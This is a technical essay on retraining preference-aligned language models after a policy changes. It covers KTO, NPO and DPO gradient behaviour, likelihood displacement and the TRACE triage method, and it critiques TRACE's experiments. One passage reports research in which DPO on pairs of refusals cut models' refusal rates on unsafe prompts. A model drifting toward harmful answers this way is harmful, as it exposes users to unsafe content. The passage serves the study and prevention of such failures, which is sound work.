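Labels on single responses can represent all four outcomes, as the safety labels in Safe RLHF do. The loss can also reflect the rejection of both responses, because with $z_0$ fixed it changes when both become less likely by the same factor, while the DPO loss doesn't. To use existing preference data, Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled every winner desirable and every loser undesirable, a shortcut they call naive. This would mislabel the winner whenever both responses are bad, so someone has to judge the responses first.

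KTO's push against a bad response is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is short for the sigmoid in the loss. It fades in both directions. The table compares the methods at $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, with each one's strength at the reference probability set to 1:

| Change from the reference | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 nats | 1 | 1.91 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
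| −10 nats | 1 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| −20 nats | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −50 nats | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

A developer who uses the original model, from before preference training, as the reference could run into the problem in the top row. Earlier training may have raised the old winner far above its original probability, in which case KTO barely lowers it. Ethayarajh and colleagues see some benefit in this, since an example that conflicts strongly with what the model has learned may be mislabeled. After a change of policy, though, one would expect correct labels to conflict strongly too. Using the current aligned model as the reference avoids the problem, because every response then starts in the second row.

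KTO also works well when good examples are scarce. A Llama-7B model trained with KTO on all the bad examples and a tenth of the good ones, with the good ones weighted about 13 times as heavily as the bad ones, still beat a model trained with DPO. But that model still had some good examples to learn from. If a prompt has only two undesirable responses, neither KTO nor NPO provides any information about what should replace them.

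### Where the probability goes

Imagine a prompt with only four possible responses. A is the old winner and B the old loser, and the new policy rejects both. C is another bad response, which wasn't in the pair, and D is the one the developer wants. If suppression multiplies the probabilities of A and B by $e^{-4}$, about 0.018, the rest follows from making the four add up to one again. For comparison, the last column shows an idealised inversion, which applies when B is acceptable and only A is not:

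| Response | Before | A and B suppressed | A and B inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (old winner) | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| B (old loser) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| C (also bad) | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| D (wanted) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Suppression reduced the combined probability of A and B from 90% to 14%, as intended. But the model now gives C more than two thirds of the time. C is still four times as probable as D, as it was before training, because the training didn't distinguish between them. Inversion, by contrast, doesn't change the probabilities of C and D, because the probability that A loses goes to B.

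This model is simplified. A real chatbot has an astronomical number of possible replies, so each letter is best read as a kind of reply. Real replies also share features, so making one less likely can make others less likely too. That helps if C is a second remedy much like the first, but hurts if D is the old winner's referral to a pharmacist without the homeopathy.

### The squeezing effect

The example also assumes that training can lower A and B equally. Suppose each response has a freely adjustable score $z$ and a probability proportional to $e^z$. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ against response $y$ lowers its score by $\eta(1 - \pi(y))$ and raises the score of every other response $j$ by $\eta\,\pi(j)$, so the most likely alternatives gain the most.

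NPO starts by pushing against A and B with equal strength. The push against A lowers A's score by $0.4\eta$, but the push against B raises A's score by $0.6\eta$, so A's score goes up. With $\eta = 0.5$, A's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.65 while B's falls to 0.24. The loss still goes down because B's log-probability falls by more than A's rises. Repeated small steps of plain gradient ascent end with A holding nearly all the probability, because the fall in B's log-probability is enough to keep lowering the loss. Training against two bad responses can therefore make the more probable one even more likely.

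*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with naming this the squeezing effect. *MaPPO* (2025) describes it as draining probability from every response except the most confident one. The effect also occurs in ordinary DPO, although in the four-response model DPO's upward and downward pushes would cancel for every response outside the pair. They don't fully cancel in real models, which write one token at a time. Once two responses diverge, the loser's later tokens follow text that the winner doesn't contain, so no upward push offsets the downward push on those tokens.

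Squeezing is worst when the unwanted response is already rare, according to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). The formula suggests that this is because, when $\pi(y)$ is near zero, the step still lowers the score by almost the full $\eta$ and still favours the likeliest alternatives, but there is hardly any unwanted probability left to remove. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, traces the damage to such "easy negatives" and finds that DPO's own fading is often too weak to prevent it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push only once a rejected response is very improbable, on the grounds that other rejected responses are still informative. The paper also reproduces the effect in a plain multi-class classifier, which suggests that the cause is the normalisation of probabilities and not anything specific to language.

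NPO's fading doesn't solve this, because it depends on how far a response has fallen from the reference, not on how rare it is. Earlier training has often made an old loser rare already, but if the reference is the current aligned model, NPO still starts pushing against it at full strength. Suppose instead that the reference is the original model, and that earlier training raised the old winner's log-probability by 5 nats and lowered the old loser's by 25. At $\beta = 0.1$, NPO's weights then start at 1.24 for the winner and 0.15 for the loser, so it mostly pushes against the response that the model is more likely to write. If the model almost never produces anything like the old loser, leaving it out altogether may be just as good.

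### When the preferred response falls too

In real models, a DPO step can make the preferred response less probable, even for the pair being trained on, although it always makes that response more probable when the scores can be adjusted freely. Inversion would be much the safer kind of update if it always behaved as in the last column of the table.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the preference loss. Both responses can become less likely as long as the log-probability of the dispreferred one falls further. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to something just as good, such as the same word with a space in front, and catastrophic if it moves to something much worse.

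They looked for the simplest case in which this happens. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model's response was a single token indicating whether it agreed. After some ordinary training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose.

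This happens because a model scores each token by taking the inner product of a vector for the token and a vector for the context. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which raises the score of any other token whose vector points that way.

An invented example with two coordinates, one for negativity and one for emphasis, shows how DPO can lower the scores of both responses. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.5, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, −1), a direction that is less emphatic and also less negative. Moving one unit along it lowers the score of "Never" by 1.75 and "No" by 0.5, and raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 1.25, as DPO requires, but "Yes" gains relative to both.

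For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts displacement. Let $S(y)$ be the sum of the context vectors that the model computes while reading response $y$, one for each token. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) of a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$ is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S(y^+), S(y^-) \rangle - \lVert S(y^+) \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The score was tested by training three models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking by score. The higher a set's scores, the further the likelihood of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict these drops.

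In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a refusal was always preferred to an answer. When both responses were refusals, as they were for more than 70% of the prompts, a reward model chose the preferred one. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another had moved probability from refusals to harmful answers.

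The CHES score, adjusted for length, identified the pairs responsible for the drop. Pairs of two refusals or two answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding ordinary training on the preferred response also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. However, the filter requires discarding most of the data. It still worked when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

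This is mildly encouraging for inversions, since a pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable response is usually the safer type. Continuing to train on comparisons between two unacceptable responses is riskier. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which both responses answered the unsafe request, refusal rates dropped much as they had on the full dataset.

Later work suggests that the problem is common in ordinary preference data. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found displacement on both training and test prompts. One pair in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset has "Female." as both the chosen and the rejected answer. In a Llama 3 8B model, the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities pointed in broadly the same direction on 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs, so a small step to lower the loser's probability would also lower the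 winner's.

DPO-Shift multiplies the loser's term in the DPO loss by a number between 0 and 1, which weakens the push against the loser. This makes the winner more probable but shrinks its margin over the loser, and Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the number close to 1. *MaPPO* also weakens the push against the loser. NPO instead keeps only the loser's term.

### Writing a third response

The main remedy is to write an acceptable response to the prompt and train the model to prefer it to the old ones, so that probability moves toward it. Sen Sharma and colleagues offer this as an option in TRACE because their NPO-style loss gives no positive signal. Their algorithm compares the new response only with the old winner.

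The four-response model shows what that leaves out. Suppose someone writes D, and training either moves D up and A down by 4 nats each, or splits the effort between two comparisons, moving D up by 4 and A and B down by 2 each:

| Response | D over A | D over A and D over B |
|---|---|---|
| A (old winner) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| B (old loser) | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| C (also bad) | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| D (wanted) | 0.74 | 0.84 |

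Either version is far better than suppression, which left D at 0.17. Nobody trained against C, but it stays rare because the freed probability goes to D. Comparing D only with the old winner leaves B at 20%, which matters only if the model was already likely to write B.

The third response has to suit its prompt, as a safe completion does. Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that trained the model to say "I don't know" when asked about the authors it was meant to forget, and the resulting models tended to say it to commonsense questions too. A developer who used the same refusal as the third response to thousands of prompts could see a similar effect.

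The replacement should probably also differ clearly from the original response. Deleting only the sentences about homeopathy from the hay fever reply would isolate the change in policy, but it would also produce the kind of near-identical pair that leads to displacement. Razin and colleagues had better results with human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models. Training on these raised both the probability of the preferred responses and the refusal rate. Nobody seems to have compared minimal edits with fresh replies after a change of policy, so this is only a reason for caution.

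The cost depends on how many pairs need a new reply. Sen Sharma and colleagues expect double rejections to be a small fraction of the data, so correcting them should cost far less than labelling everything again. That seems right for a narrow rule about homeopathy, but it is a less safe assumption for a policy that changes the tone of every answer. People write the most reliable corrections, but a language model is cheaper. Sen Sharma and colleagues used one in their experiments and did not have people check its corrections.

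They warn that a language model may introduce artefacts or "value leakage", meaning that its own values enter the data along with the new policy. The policy on hay fever rules out doses and homeopathy but allows a short referral to a pharmacist, a page on avoiding pollen, or a polite refusal. Whoever writes the replacement has to pick one, and training then favours that choice. If one model writes ten thousand replacements and ends most of them with a warning to see a doctor, the updated chatbot will probably learn the warning too, although no policy requires it. Checking each reply for compliance wouldn't catch this, because each reply complies. Human writers have habits too, but a group of them is less likely to share the same ones. A developer could also collect several acceptable replies to a prompt and train each against the old responses without ranking them against one another.

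### Learning from two wrong answers

A developer who can't get new replies might still learn something from which old response was less bad. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested this on problems with known answers. If the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is wrong, but less wrong than 11. They sampled answers from language models, threw away the correct ones, and had a language model judge which of two wrong answers was closer to correct. When they kept only the 10% of pairs with the widest gaps in the judge's scores, the best judge was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 such pairs.

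Training only on pairs of wrong answers raised the model's accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, averaged over four tasks and several ways of choosing the pairs. Its remaining errors were smaller, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. On shortest paths, accuracy rose from 14.2% to as much as 30.3%, compared with 26.8% at best when every pair had a right answer as the winner and 30.8% with a mix of both kinds of pair. Right answers helped far more on a task about filling in missing facts, where accuracy rose from 55.5% to 62.7% at best with wrong answers only, against 80.5% with right answers as winners.

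It isn't clear how much of this came from the ordering. Across tasks and methods, the judge's accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain in correct answers. If the gain came mainly from knowing which answer was less wrong, better judgements should have helped more, as they did on one task, writing short biographies.

The result carries over to policies only in part. It works for shortest paths because 8 lies between 11 and 5, so preferring 8 moves the model towards the right answer. Similarly, 140-word and 300-word replies both break a 100-word limit, but preferring the shorter one moves the model towards an acceptable length. For hay fever, preferring homeopathy to an overdose moves the model only towards a milder violation, not towards an acceptable reply. Yao and colleagues restrict their claims to problems with clear answers and warn that in social matters people may disagree about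 which statement is less wrong, or be unable to compare them. Training a model to prefer a mild stereotype to a sweeping one may still teach it the stereotype.

So it makes sense to keep the ordering of two bad responses when the less bad one is a step toward an acceptable one. Otherwise, it is better to train a reward or cost model on the ordering than the language model. A cost model like the one in Safe RLHF can represent both that one response is worse and that both are unacceptable. A developer who does train the language model on the old comparison should at least add an acceptable response that is preferred to both. Even then, a forbidden response can remain likely. In the four-response model, suppose that training on D over A, D over B and A over B raises the preferred response's score by 2 nats in each comparison and lowers the other's by 2. The changes to A's score cancel. D ends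 with a probability of 0.61 and B almost disappears, but A, which the new policy forbids, still has a probability of 0.34. Without the comparison between A and B, A's probability was 0.06.

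## Sorting old preference data under a new policy

Inverted pairs and double rejections need different training, so a developer first has to work out which old comparisons belong to each group. TRACE, short for "Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation", does this without new human labels. Sen Sharma and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), after publishing a first version in November 2025. TRACE tries to treat the two groups differently, but the experiments don't establish how much this contributes to the results.

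### Three piles

TRACE starts with an aligned model, the preference pairs that trained it, and a written new policy. A stronger language model acts as the judge. It reads the policy, a prompt and a response, and decides whether the response complies. In *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026), the code released with the ICML paper, the judge is GPT-4o. Its two verdicts put each pair in one of three piles:

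- Invert, if the old winner fails and the old loser passes.
- Punish, if both fail.
- Retain, if the old winner passes, whatever the verdict on the loser.

Lapsed pairs therefore end up under "retain". TRACE penalises the model for drifting from its old behaviour on the prompts in that group, so after a developer withdrew the formatting rule, the pair about the stained shirt would help to preserve the formatting. Keeping the formatting doesn't break the new policy, but no rule supports it any more. The judge has already identified these pairs, so it would be easy to leave them out of the penalty.

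### Deciding which conflicts matter

Some conflicts deserve more training than others. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) found this for suppression in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*. They drew 150 random groups of 32 bad responses and measured how unlearning each group affected Llama 2's alignment. Unlearning some groups improved alignment, while unlearning others made it worse. Their method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), therefore selects responses to unlearn in steps, starting with those predicted to help most, and weights each one.

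TRACE adapts the estimate behind those weights. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on conflict $i$, and let $g_J$ be the gradient of a target loss $J$ that represents following the new policy. A small training step of size $\eta$ on conflict $i$ changes the parameters $\theta$ by $-\eta g_i$, so to a first approximation

$$J(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx J(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_J, g_i\rangle$$

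If the inner product is positive, training on that conflict also lowers the target loss. TRACE sets negative products to zero and scales the rest to add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{\max(0, \langle g_J, g_i\rangle)}{\sum_k \max(0, \langle g_J, g_k\rangle)}$$

Suppose a model had only two parameters and $g_J$ were (3, 1). Three conflicts with gradients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1) would have inner products with $g_J$ of 6, 2 and −2, so their weights would be 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The exact formula also involves the curvature of the loss, but Sen Sharma and colleagues assume that the curvature is the same in every direction, so it scales every product equally and cancels out of the weights.

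They also describe the inner product as a measure of cosine similarity, which isn't quite right, because a cosine ignores the gradients' lengths. If the second gradient were (0, 4), its weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.4 even though its direction hadn't changed. Long responses tend to have larger gradients because their log-probabilities sum over more tokens, so TRACE may give some pairs more weight for reasons unrelated to the policy.

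The algorithm computes the target loss on a small batch of the sorted pairs. With a batch of 100, the size in the released code's example command, it takes 33 retained pairs with their old labels, 33 inverted pairs with the labels swapped, and 34 double rejections. In a double rejection neither response is acceptable, so the algorithm picks a random response from another prompt and treats it as better than the old winner. Instructions for cleaning a shirt might rank above the homeopathic answer about hay fever, for example. This is less harmful than it sounds because the batch only sets the weights, and the irrelevant content of the borrowed responses should partly cancel out across prompts.

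Every label in the batch that Sen Sharma and colleagues call "gold-standard" comes from the judge. Weighting may filter out scattered mistakes, because their gradients have little in common with those of the rest of the batch. It is much less likely to catch a consistent misreading of the policy, which would affect the target as well as the conflicts. TRACE also computes the weights only once, before training starts, so a conflict with a weight of zero keeps that weight throughout training.

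### One loss for three piles

The final loss adds the piles together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRACE}} = \sum_{i \in \text{invert}} w_i\,\ell_{\text{inv}}(i) + \sum_{j \in \text{punish}} w_j\,\ell_{\text{pun}}(j) + \alpha \sum_{k \in \text{retain}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

$\ell_{\text{inv}}$ is the reversed DPO loss. For a double rejection, $\ell_{\text{pun}}$ is either an NPO-style term for each response or, if there is a corrected reply, a DPO loss that prefers the correction to the old winner. The last term penalizes drift. The first version of the paper weighted only the punish pile, while the ICML version weights both kinds of conflict.

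The ICML version still calls $\ell_{\text{inv}}$ "IPO", but these experiments don't test real IPO, which would treat a strong old preference differently.

The example command from Sen Sharma and colleagues sets $\beta = 0.3$ and uses the aligned model as the reference. If that model's log-probability for the old winner is 35 nats higher than for the old loser, the reversed loss's gradient weight falls to about 0.00003 by the time the preference flips, compared with 0.03 at $\beta = 0.1$. Strong old preferences may therefore never flip on the original pairs, even if the model's new replies change.

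The other setting is $\alpha = 0.1$. The conflict weights add up to one, so with 10,000 conflicts the average weight is 0.0001. Taken literally, these values would let the drift penalty dominate wherever it competes with the conflict terms. The trained models did change, so the code presumably rescales something, but anyone reimplementing TRACE from the printed algorithm should check this first.

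### Two policy changes

Sen Sharma and colleagues built a dataset, SynthValueBench, in which the norms behind every label are known. It uses 30,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety comparisons, split into 20,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a winner that followed the old policy and a loser that violated it. The new policy kept the norms on financial crime and intellectual property, inverted the norm on personal attacks, and made the norm on public health stricter. The researchers then sorted the pairs under the new policy and checked a random 500 by hand.

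The design gives a known answer for every pair, but it makes the problem simpler than usual. Every rejected response broke the old policy, and the new policy relaxed only the rule on personal attacks, so all the inversions must come from that rule. Real data would also contain rejected responses that were acceptable but lost on style.

The other test used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF itself, whose old policy lists 19 kinds of harm. The new policy ranks these in four tiers and allows exceptions for educational, academic, therapeutic and journalistic contexts. It also requires replies, where relevant, to admit uncertainty, consider non-Western perspectives, offer constructive alternatives and point to sources. Few of the old responses are likely to do all of this, so double rejections could be common under such a policy.

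A side effect appears in one sample reply, where the TRACE model labels its points with reference numbers that a user wouldn't understand. A student asks for instructions to hack into a university's grading system for a cybersecurity project. The old model refuses and suggests legal ways to learn. The TRACE model also refuses, then gives a longer and more useful answer about learning and defence, with points labelled R1 to R4, which are the new policy's numbers for its requirements. The old responses can't have contained these labels, so the model probably picked them up from corrections written by a language model that had been given the policy (unless the policy was also in the TRACE model's prompt).

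### Results

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, all small by current standards. In the human study, annotators saw three replies to a prompt, without knowing which model wrote each, and picked the one that best followed the new policy. The replies came from TRACE, U2A, and a model retrained with DPO on fully relabelled data.

| | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
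|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred to U2A (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 87.1% | 81.8% | |
| Replies that comply with the new policy | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| Robustness test 1 (lower is better) | 11.3% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| Robustness test 2 (lower is better) | 12.8% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| HellaSwag (81.4 before the update) | 81.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

TRACE follows the new policy clearly better than U2A, but not as well as full retraining. Annotators preferred full retraining to TRACE in 68.2% of cases on PKU-SafeRLHF and 74.6% on SynthValueBench, according to the paper's first version. TRACE mostly preserved general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, hardly changed. But the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, fell by 3.2 points, compared with 0.6 for U2A.

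TRACE did worse than U2A on one robustness test, where its failure rate was more than twice that of full retraining. It did slightly better than U2A on the other, but the margins of error overlap. These results contradict the first version's claim that TRACE is almost as robust as the retrained model.

The project page also states that TRACE "closes 81.8% of the gap" between U2A and full retraining, but 81.8% is how often annotators preferred TRACE to U2A. That win rate doesn't show how much of the gap TRACE closed, which depends on the measure. In compliance with the new policy, TRACE gained 14.4 of the 18 points between U2A and full retraining, or 80%, which happens to be close to the claimed figure. On the second robustness test it gained 1.6 of 8.5 points, or 19%, and on the first it did worse than U2A.

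### How much came from the sorting?

U2A is a rather easy baseline to beat because it learns only from bad responses. Feng and colleagues had already found that, on Llama 2 with Safe RLHF data, U2A had no significant advantage over methods that also use good responses, and that adding good responses to U2A improved it. They concluded that a model has to learn what to generate as well as what to avoid. TRACE gets examples of what to generate from its inverted pairs, so it would probably outperform U2A even if its sorting were fairly crude.

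Removing one component at a time is more informative. With Llama-3.1-8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, Sen Sharma and colleagues report:

| Version | Complies with the new policy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Full TRACE | 70.7% | 70.2 |
| Without sorting | 58.1% | 70.2 |
| Without weighting | 62.8% | 69.5 |
| Without the drift penalty | 71.5% | 64.1 |

The drift penalty works as intended, preserving six points of MMLU with almost no loss in compliance. The weighting seems to help by about eight points. Sorting adds the most, at 12.6 points.

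But the version without sorting applies NPO to every pair, including those whose winners are still acceptable. The experiment therefore shows that sorting beats suppressing everything, but not that pairs with two unacceptable responses need separate treatment. To test that, a developer would invert every pair whose old winner fails under the new policy and compare the result with full TRACE.

Sen Sharma and colleagues include a baseline that uses the judge's labels for ordinary DPO. With 20,000 pairs, it reached 52.2% compliance on Llama-3.1-8B, while TRACE reached 55.9% with only 5,000. They argue that access to a good judge therefore can't explain TRACE's lead. But the instructions in their code swap the labels of inverted pairs while leaving double rejections in the data with their old labels, and the files for the DPO baselines drop the note identifying these double rejections. If the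 experiments followed these instructions, the baseline learned to prefer an unacceptable response on every double rejection. Dropping those pairs would have made the comparison fairer.

The data for the fully retrained model appears to come from the same relabelling step. If so, the "gold standard" was trained on GPT-4o's labels rather than fresh human ones, and it may have learned from the same bad pairs. GPT-4o also scored the replies for compliance, so a model that learned GPT-4o's mistakes about the policy would score higher for repeating them. This makes the human study the more important evidence.

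It isn't clear which procedure produced that study's 81.8% figure. In the first version, Sen Sharma and colleagues write that they applied TRACE and U2A to a model already trained on the new policy, to bring it back to the old one. But the annotators had to choose the reply that best followed the new policy, so a method that worked perfectly should have lost. The ICML material reports the same 81.8% but describes the update as going from the old policy to the new one.

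The percentages also look inconsistent. U2A beat TRACE in 12.9% of cases on PKU-SafeRLHF, which leaves 5.3% unaccounted for, although annotators had to pick one reply. If the win rates came from pooled picks among three replies, the odds should multiply. TRACE's odds of 4.5 to 1 over U2A and full retraining's 2.1 to 1 over TRACE would imply that retraining beats U2A about 91% of the time, not 87.1%. Averaging over three models might explain some of this. The order of the three methods is probably right, but the exact margins deserve little weight.

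### When the judge is wrong

Sorting takes two verdicts per pair, and a single wrong one can move the pair to the wrong pile:

| True outcome | Judge wrong about the old winner | Judge wrong about the old loser |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Punish | Retain (no harm) |
| Lapse | Invert | Retain (no harm) |
| Inversion | Retain | Punish |
| Both rejected | Retain | Invert |

The bottom right cell is the false dichotomy again, this time because the judge was too lenient with the old loser. How often this happens depends on the mix of pairs as well as on the judge, so a judge that works well on one policy change could do badly on the next. Suppose the judge gets 90% of verdicts right, and consider only pairs whose old winner now fails. If 80% of them are double rejections, about 31% of the pairs it marks "invert" will have an unacceptable loser. If only 10% are double rejections, about 1% will.

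The four-response model used earlier for suppression illustrates the effect of each mistake. The old winner, A, starts with a probability of 60%, the old loser, B, with 30%, and D, a good reply outside the pair, with 2%. If B is unacceptable, inverting the pair by mistake leaves the chance of an acceptable reply at 2%, whereas suppressing both A and B would have raised it to 17%. If B is acceptable, inverting the pair raises that chance from 32% to 62%, but suppressing both by mistake lowers it to 22%. Suppressing a pair that should be inverted can therefore leave the model worse than before, because it suppresses an acceptable reply that the model already gave fairly often.

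These figures don't measure severity. Raters marked the old loser as the worse response, so when both responses are unacceptable, a mistaken inversion will often train the model towards the more harmful one. In the hay fever example, the more harmful reply is the one that gives a drug and a dose. It seems sensible to make the judge stricter about old losers where a bad reply could hurt somebody, and more lenient where the policy is about tone.

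When it is unclear whether a pair is an inversion or a double rejection, we can still correct it without deciding. The old winner is unacceptable in both cases, so a new acceptable reply should beat it. TRACE's optional correction makes this comparison and does not involve the old loser. That was a weakness for known double rejections, but it is an advantage when we don't know whether the loser is acceptable.

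Sen Sharma and colleagues tested an imperfect judge by flipping some of the sorting labels and measuring compliance with the new policy:

| Labels flipped | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| 10% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 55.3% |
| 20% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 54.7% |

TRACE with a fifth of its labels wrong still beat U2A with none wrong, which is encouraging. But the table combines all kinds of sorting error, so we can't tell from it whether mistaken inversions did more damage than mistaken punishments. Real judges' errors also tend to cluster. A judge that reads "may give advice" as "must give advice" will make the same mistake on thousands of pairs, which is likely to harm training more than the same number of random flips.

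Their slides mention a further comparison with Robust DPO, a method for noisy labels, although the table of results in their repository leaves it out. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same known chance $\varepsilon$, below one half, of being the wrong way round. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the DPO loss with the labels as recorded and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with them swapped. Their loss is

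$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, the loss for the true order has a coefficient of $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1 - 2\varepsilon$ in the numerator, and the two terms for the wrong order cancel. This leaves the DPO loss on the correct label, but with a larger estimation error. For a simplified model, Chowdhury and colleagues proved an error bound that grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 when 10% of labels are wrong and 1.67 when 20% are.

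Correcting flipped labels could help when the judge missed or invented an inversion, because one of the two orders is then right. It can't help when the judge recorded a double rejection as an inversion, because both responses are forbidden and changing "L beats W" to "W beats L" still makes a forbidden response the winner. A robust method for sorted data would need a noise model that covers every outcome, including the chance that neither response is acceptable.

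### Leaving pairs out, or starting from the policy

Other developers simply leave bad pairs out, as SafeDPO does when both responses are unsafe. *SURE* (2026) scores several responses to each prompt for safety and makes a preference pair from every two whose scores differ. Four responses with scores of 3, 3, 1 and 0 give five pairs, because the two that tie aren't paired. Two equally safe or equally unsafe responses are therefore never compared with each other, so a tie doesn't push the model toward either one.

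Leaving out pairs in which both responses are rejected avoids the side effects of suppression, but it doesn't make either response less likely. A ranking also doesn't show whether any response is acceptable. *SURE* fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, so if all the responses were unsafe, the model would be trained on an unsafe one unless the developer also set a minimum score.

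*PolicyAlign* (2026) uses no old preference pairs. A strong language model reads the new policy and writes training scenarios. The model being updated then learns from its own responses to these scenarios, with the aim of following the policy without having it in the prompt. This avoids sorting errors and works for developers who no longer have the original data. It suits a new rule about something the old data never covered. For a reversed rule, the old pairs have an advantage because they contain the prompts on which the model learned the old preference. Scenarios written from the policy alone might miss some of these prompts, and the old preference could persist on those prompts unnoticed.

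## What remains after a preference is inverted

After a successful update, a model gives blunt critiques to users who ask for criticism and reverses its ranking of the old response pairs. It may still carry a residue, either a trace of the old preference or a side effect of removing it. The old preference might be suppressed rather than removed, so that a little more training brings the gentle critiques back. Or the reversal might have spread, making the model blunt with a user whose dog has died. Preventing one of these problems probably makes the other more likely, since training hard enough to remove a preference everywhere gives other preferences more chance to change.

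### Training on a competing preference

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran DPO twice in a row on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a different objective each time. In one experiment, they used Anthropic's human comparisons to train first on harmlessness and then on helpfulness, and repeated the experiment in the opposite order. They measured every margin against the original model, so a margin of zero means training made no difference.

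| Order of training | Margin on the earlier objective | Pairs shifted towards the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925, then 0.707 | 67.0%, then 61.4% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731, then 0.228 | 66.1%, then 55.4% |

Helpfulness lost 69% of its margin and harmlessness lost 24%, but neither fell back to the original model's level, which would be 50% in the last column.

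Individual pairs varied a lot around the averages. Bhandari and colleagues also compared each pair's log-probabilities per token before and after the second round. After harmlessness training, 39% of the helpfulness pairs had improved even though the average had fallen. The quarter of pairs with the strongest preferences lost the most, and the quarter with the weakest lost almost nothing.

Results differed on other datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs compare a refusal with a clearly unsafe reply, the harmlessness margin rose from 14.1 to 16.9 after helpfulness training. When the training order was reversed, the average helpfulness margin rose, but the share of pairs that shifted towards the preferred reply fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. A developer who tracked only the average would have missed the damage. Training for honesty improved instruction following, and training for instruction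 following improved honesty.

These objectives compete, but none of them reverses another. Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs with exactly flipped labels, and in Anthropic's data fewer than 1% of prompts overlapped. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its DPO gradient, so the cosine between the new gradient and the old one is −1. Bhandari and colleagues measured average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, so the second objective's gradient was roughly at right angles to the first's, although noise in small batches also pulls a cosine towards zero. Their results show how much a preference weakens when training doesn't target it, and a direct reversal could remove much more of it.

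### Reversing an opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues came closer to a true inversion in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). They took 200 survey questions that most American Democrats answered one way and most Republicans another. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of the two parties' answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic, and then trained each copy again on a new mixture.

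A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on example answers could bring every copy back to an even balance, using a mixture with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO preserved more of the old leaning. With DPO, balanced data left each copy close to where it had started, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even balance.

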